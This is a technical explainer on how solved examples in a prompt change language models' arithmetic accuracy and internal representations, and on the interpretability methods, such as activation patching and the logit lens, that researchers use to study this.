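# How in-context examples change arithmetic computation and internal representations in language models

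## Prompts with and without examples, and how a transformer processes them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to solve a task, or solve it more reliably, because the prompt contains solved examples of it. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, do not change. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this ability because researchers can generate thousands of problems with known answers and change one symbol at a time. Most of the research uses open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2024, because anyone can download their weights and read or alter their internal states.

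An in-context example, also called a demonstration or a shot, is a solved problem placed in the prompt before the query, which is the unsolved problem at the end. How much the examples contribute depends on what the query leaves out, and four short prompts show the range.

| Prompt | Answer to the query alone | Answer that fits the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1+3+4=8. 6+6+3= | 15 | 15 |
| 5→8, 1→4, 2→ | none | 5 |
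| 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= | 6 | 7 |
| dc=c, cl=p, jp=l, dp= | none | p |

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, study sums like 6+6+3. The query contains everything needed for the calculation, so an example can at most show what kind of answer should follow. A language model continues text, and text containing "6+6+3=" might continue with a numeral, the word "fifteen", a letter as in algebra, or a blank for a pupil to fill in. The example "1+3+4=8." suggests a numeral followed by a full stop, but the number 8 doesn't help with calculating the new sum.

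The arrow prompt is different because "2→" has no right answer without the examples. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, call this task add-k, in which every example adds the same unstated integer k, here 3. The pair 5→8 fits both "add 3" and "double and subtract 2", but 1→4 rules out the doubling. Hu and colleagues chose the task because in many other tests the query itself hints at the answer. For example, "Taylor Swift→" suggests a profession regardless of the examples.

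In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the examples contradict the query's ordinary answer, 6. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, call this off-by-one addition. A model that follows the examples has to compute the ordinary sum and then add one, while a model that ignores them outputs 6. The examples therefore have to override a familiar rule, whereas in the arrow prompt they only supply a missing one.

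The letters in the last row come from the kind of sequence used in *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). Each letter stands for an element of a finite group. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, under a few fixed rules. One rule is that the set contains an identity, an element that leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Here "dc=c" shows that d is the identity, so dp=p. The letters receive new meanings at random in the next sequence, so a model can't use anything it has stored about the letter d. Todd and colleagues train small transformers on such sequences, while the studies of the other three prompts use existing language models. Their results therefore concern what a transformer can learn to do with examples, and are only indirect evidence about what a model like Llama does.

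### Shots, and the sense of "learning"

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, because that many fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens. The arithmetic studies often use far fewer, with one example in most of the work on 6+6+3 and five in most of the work on add-k.

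The use of "zero-shot" has also changed. A zero-shot prompt in the GPT-3 paper still included a plain-English instruction, such as a request to translate. In the arithmetic studies it is usually just "6+6+3=" or "2→", sometimes preceded by a few words like "The result of". A zero-shot failure therefore means different things depending on the prompt. A model that gets "6+6+3=" wrong has failed at a solvable problem, but a model could get "2→" right only by luck. Brown and colleagues note that a zero-shot task can be "unfairly hard" even for people, for example when someone is asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash without being told what the table should contain. "6+6+3=" has the same problem to a lesser degree.

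Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, trains it further on solved problems and changes its weights, which stay changed after the session ends. An in-context example changes only the model's internal states, the vectors it calculates while processing one prompt, so the example has no effect once it is removed. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" without settling whether a model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also uses the term broadly, but notes that practitioners often reserve it for cases where the model seems to learn a new task from the prompt.

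### Numbers as tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split numbers. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), 100 is one token in Llama-3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a separate token for a space before the digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that early Llama models also split numbers into single digits, while newer ones have a token for every number of up to three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45.

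A model predicts one token at a time. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out that Llama-3 has to produce all the digits of a three-digit result in one step, while Gemma and Mistral produce the leading digit first, then run again with that digit added to the prompt. For 6+6+3, a digit-by-digit model has to output "1" before "5". To get the 1 right, it must already have accounted for the units adding up to more than nine.

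Tokenization also affects how experiments are designed. If a number is one token, it has one position in the prompt where a researcher can look for it, and the answer is one vocabulary entry with one score. For this reason, Polyakov and colleagues keep their numbers to 20 or below for three of their four models, and go up to 999 only with Llama-3.1-8B. Ye and colleagues run most of their analysis on Gemma-2 (9B) with numbers from 0 to 9. Tokenization can also change what a result means. If a model handles hundreds, tens and units separately, this could follow from the tokens in Gemma, but *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that in a model with multi-digit tokens it must be a property of the model's internal structure.

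### The residual stream and what writes to it

The models discussed here are transformers, which start by replacing each token with a vector from a learned table called the embedding matrix. In Llama-3-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each token position. The running total at a position is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and a later layer can use an earlier layer's work only by reading what that layer added.

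Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward networks). In the notation of Polyakov and colleagues, the state at position t after layer k is

$$h_t^{(k)} = h_t^{(k-1)} + a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}$$

where a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that each component applies to its input. Written out over all layers, the final state is the original embedding plus every attention output plus every MLP output at that position. Researchers can therefore remove one term, or copy it over from another prompt, and observe what happens to the answer.

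An attention head moves information from one position to another. At position t it compares the current vector with the vectors at positions 1 to t and gives each a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then adds a weighted mixture of transformed vectors to the stream at t:

$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, h_j^{(k-1)}\, W_{OV}$$

Here α is the attention weight and W_OV is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. The weights determine where the head reads from, and the matrix determines what information it takes from there and in what form it writes it. A head can attend strongly to the 8 in "1+3+4=8" and copy the fact that the token is a numeral, the value 8, or something else, and we cannot tell which from the weights alone. (The literature also uses "query" for a vector inside the head that helps to compute the weights, which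 is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all.

The sum runs only over j ≤ t, so a head never reads from later tokens. The internal states for "1+3+4=8." are therefore the same whatever query follows.

An MLP works on the vector at one position and takes no direct input from any other. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give its form as

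$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

with g a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. One common reading treats each entry, or neuron, as a pattern detector. A column of W_in determines which pattern in the stream activates the neuron, and a row of W_out is the vector that the neuron then adds, in proportion to its activation. A neuron might, for instance, respond when the stream contains both a 6 and a 9 as numbers to add, and push the output towards 15. It could do so only after some attention head had brought both numbers to the same position.

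Layers run in a fixed order, as steps of a calculation. A head in layer 20 can use anything that layers 1 to 19 left in the stream, but an MLP in layer 15 cannot use what that head writes. The order within a layer depends on the architecture. In the sequential design that Ferrando and colleagues describe, which the Llama models follow, the heads write first and the MLP reads the updated stream. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP both read the same earlier state h(k−1), so only later layers can use what the heads write.

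After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and only differences between logits count:

$$\frac{P(15)}{P(12)} = e^{\,\mathrm{logit}(15) - \mathrm{logit}(12)}$$

If the logit for "15" is one point higher than the logit for "12", "15" is about 2.7 times as probable. If it is three points higher, "15" is about 20 times as probable. Interpretability researchers often measure logit differences, partly because they show when a component has changed the relative probability of two answers, even if the top answer stays the same.

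### One pass over "6+6+3="

Without an example, Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits the query into six tokens, not counting the start-of-text marker, and the embedding matrix maps each one to a vector. Both 6s start from the same vector because this model uses position information only inside its attention heads.

At the first 6, there is no earlier part of the sum to read, so the stream can hold information about that 6 but nothing else in the problem. At the second 6, heads can fetch the earlier 6 and the plus sign, so the model could in principle compute the partial sum 12 there. At the 3, all the operands are available, and the architecture allows the model to compute 15. But the final state at the 3 yields the logits for the next token, which should be "=". The logits for the token after "=" come only from the final state at "=".

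The stream at "=" begins as the embedding of an equals sign, which is the same in every sum and contains no information about 6, 6 or 3. Attention heads must bring in everything that distinguishes 15 from other answers within the model's 32 layers. They may bring the operands, which MLPs at "=" then combine, or partial results from earlier positions, or both. In every case, the answer has to form at this last position, the answer position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) adds that only the last position has access to the whole prompt, which makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on the whole prompt.

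With "1+3+4=8." in front, the prompt has fourteen tokens. The weights and the starting vectors of the six query tokens stay the same. Apart from the effect of the query tokens' later positions, any difference in the query's internal states must begin with attention heads that read from the eight new positions. Some of these heads may act at the final "=", and others at the operands and plus signs before it, from which further heads can pass the effect on to the "=".

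The order of the tokens also limits where the useful information can start. In "1+1=3", the 3 is the first sign that the rule differs from ordinary arithmetic. "5→" does not determine k until the 8 appears, "dc=" does not determine the role of d until the second c, and "1+3+4=" does not show whether a numeral or a word comes next. In all four prompts, the answer token of an example is the earliest position whose internal state can contain the useful information from that example. Attention heads then have to carry that information from the answer token, or from a later token, to the end of the prompt.

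## Why some models fail a sum alone and solve it after an example

GPT-3 got many sums wrong when its prompt contained only the question, and far fewer when solved sums came first. Brown and colleagues tested the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems of each type. They phrased each problem as a question, such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:", and accepted only exact answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for addition, with the zero-shot and few-shot figures listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

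| Length of the numbers | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 2 digits | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| up to 3 digits | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| up to 4 digits | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| up to 5 digits | 0.65 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved nearly every two-digit sum. A single solved sum can't teach a model to add, so GPT-3 must already have had most of what it needed to add such numbers. With five-digit numbers, it still got more than 90% of the sums wrong after several examples. Examples also helped fairly little with two-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 29.2%.

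The full GPT-3 with no examples did better than every smaller version with them. Even with examples, the 13-billion-parameter version solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions. Brown and colleagues concluded that correct calculation depends on adaptation to the task, or "at the very least recognition of the task".

### The gap in open models

The largest gap between accuracy with and without examples is in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave it addition questions in the format used for GPT-3, with a first number below 100 and a second of at most 50. It got 1.6% right with no examples and 88.2% with two.

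Polyakov and colleagues gave models problems that involved adding, subtracting or multiplying three numbers. One example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%, and more examples brought no further gain. Half of the problems were written in numerals and half in English words. On a separate test set, the gain was larger for words (25.7% to 50.0%) than for numerals (48.6% to 64.3%). That set had only about 70 problems of each kind, so the gain on numerals is about eleven more correct answers.

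In contrast, *The Lookahead Limitation* reports that models add two three-digit numbers almost equally well with or without one solved sum before the question. Its prompts were bare sums such as "147 + 255 =". The exact figures are for the first digit of the answer, which Gemma and Mistral generate as a separate token.

| Model | Problems | No example (%) | With examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
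| GPT-J-6B | two numbers, addition | 1.6 | 88.2 (two examples) |
| GPT-J-6B | two numbers, multiplication | 5.4 | 35.9 (two examples) |
| Pythia-12B | three numbers, up to 20 | 28.3 | 52.1 (one) |
| MPT-7B | three numbers, up to 20 | 6 | 43 (one) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | three numbers, up to 999 | 30.0 | 76.7 (one) |
| Gemma-2-2B | two numbers, first digit only | 92.2 | 94.6 (one) |
| Mistral-7B | two numbers, first digit only | 94.0 | 96.2 (one) |
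| Gemma-2-9B | two numbers, first digit only | 98.8 | 99.2 (one) |

The size of the gap depends on the problems as well as the model. Llama-3-8B solved 99 to 100% of the two-number sums in *The Lookahead Limitation* with no example, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B solved only 30% of Polyakov's three-number problems. The two tests differ in the number of operands, the operations and the phrasing, so we can't tell which of these matters most.

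### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for the gap, and they make different predictions about the wrong answers and about what examples can do.

| Explanation | Wrong answers without an example | Expected effect of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can calculate the answer but doesn't output it in the right form | words, symbols, or the right number in the wrong notation | a large gain from one or two examples, then little more; clearer wording should also help |
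| The model starts a different calculation | correct answers to some other problem | a gain if the examples make the intended operation clear |
| The model lacks the ability | wrong numbers | little or no gain |
| The example only narrows the range of plausible numbers | numbers of the wrong size | a modest gain, and less when the possible answers cover a wide range |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. GPT-3's results suggest a mixture, since a lack of ability can't explain its zero-shot errors on two-digit sums but is consistent with its few-shot errors on five-digit sums.

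The range explanation is the easiest to test with the numbers above. Polyakov and colleagues restricted the answers for Pythia-12B to whole numbers from 1 to 20. Guessing evenly within that range would give the right answer 5% of the time, but Pythia-12B gained about 24 percentage points from one example. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 47 points working with numbers up to 999, where a single solved problem provides very little information about the size of the next answer. An example might still help a model choose between two close candidates by indicating the range, but this can hardly be the main effect.

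### What the wrong answers look like

Sorting the zero-shot outputs by type would be the best behavioural test of the other explanations. Polyakov et al. and Razeghi et al. report how many answers were wrong but don't classify the errors, so the evidence comes from other models and tasks.

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites experiments by Fujisawa and Kanai in which models began to give non-numeric responses as the numbers in the problems grew. The form explanation predicts such responses, but a model might also give them because it has not computed an answer.

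Other outputs may come from the wrong calculation. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model trained to follow instructions, on adding three-digit numbers in base 9, where digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. The prompt stated the base in plain English but gave no examples, and the model scored 8.8%, with a reported margin of 10.5 points. The paper notes that ordinary base-10 addition would sometimes give the right answer by accident, as in 236+321=557, which has no carries and so is the same in both bases. If the digits are random, about one such sum in seven has no carries, so a model that always added in base 10 would score roughly 14%, which is within the margin. The result is consistent with GPT-3.5-turbo reading the request as ordinary addition, but the paper doesn't classify the individual answers, so this is a guess.

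A third type of error is a number close to the right one. *The Lookahead Limitation* gives the examples of 391 instead of 401 for 246+155, and 400 instead of 398 for 256+142. In these cases the model has recognised the task and produced a number of the right size, but carried incorrectly.

All three types of error therefore occur, but nobody has shown how common each is in the models with the largest gaps. Pythia-12B's larger gain on problems in words may partly come from correcting the answer format. If the model answers "six + six + three =" with "15", scoring counts this as wrong, and an example written in words could prevent that mistake. But calculating with number words may also be harder for the model, which would explain the lower scores both with and without an example.

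### How many examples the models need

If examples mainly show what kind of answer to give, one or two should be enough. GPT-J-6B fits this prediction well. Its accuracy on addition was 88.2% with two examples, 91.4% with four, 89.6% with eight and 88.6% with sixteen. Pythia-12B's accuracy also stopped improving after the first example.

Razeghi and colleagues replaced the name of the operation with "#", so that a question read "What is 24 # 18?" and only the examples could show that "#" meant addition. GPT-J-6B scored 7.8% with two examples and was still improving at sixteen, where it reached 26.2%. Accuracy stayed low even with many examples when the model had to infer the operation, so the sudden jump on ordinary addition is unlikely to come from working out the operation from scratch. The "#" itself may explain part of the difference between this task and ordinary addition, since an unfamiliar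 symbol could disturb the calculation even after the model has inferred its meaning.

In the same paper, GPT-J-6B converted decades to years correctly 3.1% of the time with no examples, 76.5% with two and 100% with sixteen. The conversion only requires putting a zero at the end of the number, so it seems unlikely that the calculation was too difficult for the model. However, the examples also show this pattern, so the model could have copied it without using anything it had learned about decades.

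### The effect of wording

Polyakov and colleagues also tested seven ways of phrasing the same problem. They report one accuracy figure for each phrasing and model but don't state how many examples the prompts contained. The prompts almost certainly contained one example, because the figures for Pythia-12B average 52.1%, exactly its overall one-shot accuracy, and the figures for the other models are also much closer to their one-shot than to their zero-shot results.

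| Phrasing | Pythia-12B (%) | MPT-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result of x\*y\*z = | 85 | 85 | 88 |
| x\*y\*z = | 33.3 | 60 | 82 |
| The result of x+y+z = | 76.7 | 28.3 | 98 |
| x+y+z = | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Adding the words "The result of" raises Pythia-12B's accuracy by about 52 points on multiplication and 37 on addition, more than the 24 points it gains on average from an example. The words add nothing to the calculation, so much of the model's difficulty must lie in recognising what the text calls for. But the prompt presumably already included an example with the answer in the right form. If that example had fully shown the model what form to use, the extra words would have been redundant. Either one bare equation is weak evidence to the model of what comes next, or the words also make it more likely to start the right calculation.

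The other models don't show the same effect. In MPT-7B the words help with multiplication but not with addition, and in Llama-3.1-8B they make little difference to either. Each phrasing was tested on only 50 or 60 problems, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. For the two models tested on smaller numbers, the high multiplication scores are also partly due to the test design. Their problems multiply three positive whole numbers with a product of 20 or less, so the numbers are small and in most cases at least one of them is 1.

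In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) found a related effect in Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming. Given three examples, Codex did worse on sums with seven-digit results when the question used "+" than when it used "plus". They suggest that a prompt without examples may leave unclear whether to add numbers or join strings of characters. In many programming languages "+" does both, so "12"+"34" gives "1234".

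### What examples don't fix

The results so far favour the explanation that the model already has the ability but the prompt fails to bring it out. This explanation is not enough for harder problems. Akyürek and Akyürek put commas or spaces between the digits of every number, in both the examples and the query. Codex now failed, even though the examples still showed the exact form of the answer. It improved considerably when the examples also showed each step of the addition, including the carries. So an ability that works in a familiar notation may not work in a new one, and a few solved sums without the steps are not enough to fix this.

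Models show a similar limit on sums with more numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* tested Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma-2 and Llama-3-8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each length. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of operands grew, with and without an example.

The paper attributes the decline to the way models anticipate carries. To output the first digit of 147+255, a model needs to know whether the tens column will carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so the answer depends on the units column, where 7+5 does produce a carry. According to the paper, the models look only one column ahead and have to guess in such cases. With k operands, the largest possible carry is

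$$c_{\max}(k) = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. A larger maximum carry means that the next column alone settles the first digit less often. The paper calculates that a model with this limit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two operands, 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven.

Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models roughly follow this curve or fall below it, both with no example and with one. One example therefore doesn't substantially increase the number of operands they can handle, which makes sense if the limit lies in the calculation. Models can score above the curve, however. The 97.4% figure was calculated as if all 19 possible sums of two digits were equally likely. With random digits, the most common sum is 9, which comes up one time in ten and lowers the expected score to 95%. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% with no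 example, so it must have some information about the units column or be good at guessing.

### Training data and different calculations for different sums

The ability that examples bring out also seems to depend on the numbers in the problem. GPT-J-6B's training text is public, so Razeghi and colleagues could count how often each number appears in it. The model was more accurate on problems whose first number was among the most common 10% than on those whose first number was among the rarest 10%. For multiplication, this gap was 18.0 percentage points with no example and 77.6 with two. For addition, it rose from 8.4 to 16.8.

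So the examples helped much more on problems with common numbers. This is roughly what would happen if the examples only told the model what form of answer to give. When accuracy is near zero, it can't differ much between problems. Once the model starts answering in the right form, its scores show that it is better at some problems than others. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the higher accuracy. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, which could produce much of the same pattern. The paper's figures do show that a model's average score can hide large differences between problems.

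Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, argue that a model may use different methods for different sums. They gave Gemma-2-2b sums of two numbers, with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. To find the important attention heads, they copied each head's output from the run on one sum into the run on another and measured how much this changed the answer. The important heads differed between four-digit and eight-digit sums. They also differed between sums of two equally long numbers and sums in which one number had a single digit.

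This makes the second explanation more plausible, since a model with several methods could use the wrong one. But Sun and colleagues put two examples of the same length as the query in every prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether an example makes the model switch methods. They also found that using more than two examples made little difference to accuracy. Their measure covers only attention heads. Gemma-2-2b reads numbers digit by digit, so longer numbers take up more positions, and the model may need different heads to collect the digits even if it then does the same calculation.

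### Newer and instruction-tuned models

Recent measurements mostly use word problems and have the model write out its reasoning before the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. In recent strong open models, the examples mainly brought the output into the expected format and did not improve the reasoning. Weaker models may still benefit, according to the paper.

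*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports mixed results for base models, which have had no extra training to follow instructions. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. On GSM8K, examples raised the score of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 56.7% to 73.9% and SmolLM-3B's score from 86.5% to 93.3%. All three Qwen3 models did slightly worse with examples, with the 8-billion-parameter version dropping from 97.7% to 93.0%. The paper concludes that examples help both base and instruction-tuned models, and that base models rely on them less, but its GSM8K results support this only for some of the base models. Allowing 20 attempts may also hide a gap like the one in Pythia-12B, because a model that usually answers in the wrong form needs to get it right only once.

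We can't tell from either study whether a current instruction-tuned model would fail a bare "6+6+3=" and solve it after an example. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is the most recent model with a large measured gap between its accuracy with and without examples on bare three-number problems. For simple two-number sums, the gap was already small in the Gemma-2 models and Mistral-7B.

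## Methods for locating operands, answers and the signal from examples

When Pythia-12B fails "6+6+3=", it may never have arrived at 15, or it may have arrived at 15 and then output something else. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the model's internal states. Some methods only read a state, for instance to check whether the number 15 can be recovered from it. Others change a state during a run and record what happens to the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, draws this distinction between the logit lens, which reads states, and activation patching, which changes them. The distinction is important because a number can be readable in a state that has no influence on the answer.

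### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Polyakov and colleagues apply it to in-context examples in four steps.

1. Run the model on "1+3+4=8. 6+6+3=" and store the output of every MLP and attention module at every position.
2. Run the model on "6+6+3=" alone, with padding in front so that both prompts have the same number of tokens. The padding consists of spaces followed by a start-of-text marker. In preliminary tests, the model was more accurate with this padding than with other kinds.
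3. Repeat the second run, but replace one output with the stored one. This could be the output of the first layer's MLP at the position of the 8, where the second prompt has only padding. The model calculates everything after that point from the altered state.
4. Compare the logits of the right answer and the original wrong answer before and after the replacement.

They include only problems that the model gets wrong without the example and right with it. If r is the right answer and r̃ the wrong answer from the run without the example, the patching effect is

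$$\mathrm{PE} = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}(r,\tilde r) - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}(r,\tilde r), \qquad \mathrm{LD}(r,\tilde r) = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(\tilde r)$$

The logits in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Token | Logit without the example | Logit after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| fifteen | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

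Without the example, the model outputs "fifteen", so "fifteen" is the wrong answer in the formula. The logit difference is 9.0 − 11.0 = −2.0 before the patch and 12.0 − 10.5 = 1.5 after it, so the patching effect is 3.5. The patch therefore multiplies the ratio of the probability of "15" to that of "fifteen" by about 33.

But the patch hasn't corrected any arithmetic, because the model already had the right number in the wrong notation. The patch has made numerals more likely in general without helping the model choose between them. In the row for "12", the logit of "15" is 2.0 points higher than that of "12" in both runs, so the effect measured against "12" would be zero.

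A high patching effect is therefore evidence about the calculation only when the original wrong answer was a different number, and even then the example might have helped indirectly. Polyakov and colleagues average their effects over problems written in numerals and in words, so the figures may mix both kinds of error. In further experiments, they change the example's answer from "8" to "15", "eight" or "fifteen", which gives some idea of how much the form matters.

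Their effects are also measured in raw logits, which makes them hard to compare between models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the effect by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. If the invented run with the example had a logit difference of 4.0, the patch would recover 3.5 of 6.0 points, or about 0.58. They prefer logit differences to probabilities, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. When the right answer's probability is already near zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

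### What a patching result depends on

Patching finds only components that process what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying states between these prompts can reveal where the model processes the name, but not which component makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

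In the arithmetic experiment, the two prompts differ in everything the example contains, including its digits, equals sign and form of answer, so a large effect at the position of the 8 could come from any of these. Ye and colleagues use a narrower contrast, between "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=" and "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". These prompts have the same length without padding and differ only in the answers to the examples, so any effect must begin with the changed answers.

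Results also depend on how researchers construct the prompt that lacks the information. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods, adding random noise to the embeddings of important tokens and replacing these tokens with similar ones. In their search for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. In GPT-2 small, they also found different attention heads for the same task depending on the method. They suspect that noise creates internal states unlike those that ordinary text produces, and they recommend replacing tokens instead. A similar concern applies to padding with a run of spaces followed by a start-of-text marker, since this is also unusual text, but they didn't test it.

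The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Polyakov and colleagues copy states from a successful run into a failing one to test whether a state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Ye and colleagues test whether a state is necessary for the unusual answer by copying states from the ordinary sums into the run that follows the unusual rule.

Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic gates to explain why the two directions can give different results. Suppose a model needs one head to supply the form of the answer and another to supply the operation. Copying only one head's output into the failing run has no effect, because the other head's contribution is still missing, but disrupting either head in the successful run spoils the answer. If both heads instead supply the same information, copying either one is enough to restore the answer, while disrupting only one has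 no effect.

A state that restores the answer when patched alone may not be where the model computed the answer. If patching the output of an MLP in layer 15 restores the answer, that output could depend on information that an attention head retrieved in layer 10. The patch includes the result of that earlier step without repeating it.

### Other ways to change or trace a run

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
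| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | a prompt and a component to disable | the change in the answer | what the component contributed, or whether others can replace it |
| Path patching | two prompts and a connection between components | the effect of one component through that connection | what information the connection carries |
| Edge attribution patching | two prompts and the model's gradients | an estimated effect for every connection | the exact effect of a large change |
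| Information flow routes | one prompt and a threshold | a graph of the largest contributions | whether the answer would change without them |
| Logit lens | one intermediate state | a ranking of possible tokens | information stored in another form, or whether the model uses what is readable |
| Linear probe | many states with known labels | the accuracy of reading a quantity | whether the model uses the quantity |

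Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better justified than zeros, because zero has no special meaning for a component's output. They generally recommend using the output from another prompt, which lets researchers change one piece of information and keep the rest. Ye and colleagues, for example, replace a head's output with its output on ordinary sums.

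A component can be important even if ablating it has little effect, because in some models other heads compensate when researchers disable one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would show only the remaining 30%.

Path patching restricts a change to one route through the model. Ye and colleagues run the model on the off-by-one examples, but replace one head's output with its output from the run on ordinary sums. They let this change reach only a chosen target, such as the information that a later head copies, and record the target's altered state. They then insert that state into another run on the off-by-one examples and measure the answer.

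For the query "3+3=", F is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. They express the result as a relative logit difference:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

If, in a made-up example, the value is −4 for the off-by-one run, 6 for the ordinary run and −1 for the patched run, then r is 3/(−10), or −30%. This means the patch moved the model 30% of the way back to ordinary addition. An r of −100% would mean the patch had removed the whole effect of the unusual examples.

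Path patching can show whether a head influences the answer only through a second head, or directly, with the second head strengthening or weakening the effect. These two cases look the same in ordinary patching. Polyakov and colleagues name path patching as a next step but don't use it, so their evidence doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Testing every path separately takes many runs. The attention heads of Llama-3-8B alone form about half a million pairs in different layers. Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. An edge is a connection between two components, and a gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when a state changes slightly. If z is the output that passes along the edge and x the input it reaches, the estimated effect is

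$$(z_{\text{with example}} - z_{\text{without example}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathrm{LD}}{\partial x}$$

For example, if an entry of z rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the gradient is 4, the estimate is 0.5 × 4 = 2 logits. This assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole change, which may not be true because MLPs and attention weights respond nonlinearly. The method is best for finding candidates that researchers can then test by actual patching. Polyakov and colleagues use it to look for connections between early MLPs and attention modules.

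Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method works backwards from the final prediction, without a second prompt or an altered run. At each step, it scores the terms that were added together by how much they contribute to the sum, and keeps those above a threshold as connections in a graph. Polyakov and colleagues set the threshold to 0.035 for OPT-6.7B and 0.050 for Llama-3.1-8B. A lower threshold gives a denser graph, so the two models' connection counts aren't directly comparable. They couldn't apply the method to Pythia-12B without substantial changes, because its attention heads and MLPs work in parallel. A large contribution can also be irrelevant to the answer, or another component may cancel it.

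### Reading a state with the logit lens or a probe

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the output of the last layer. If "15" gets the highest score at "=" after layer 20, the state there already favours this answer. The method needs no training, but it works only if the model stores the information in roughly the form that the last layer uses.

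A readable number can also have more than one origin. In "1+3+4=8", if the logit lens shows "4" at the equals sign, it could be the partial sum 1+3 or a copy of the third operand. Polyakov and colleagues choose examples whose partial sums all differ, which prevents them from confusing 1+3 with 3+4 but doesn't by itself rule out confusing a partial sum with an operand.

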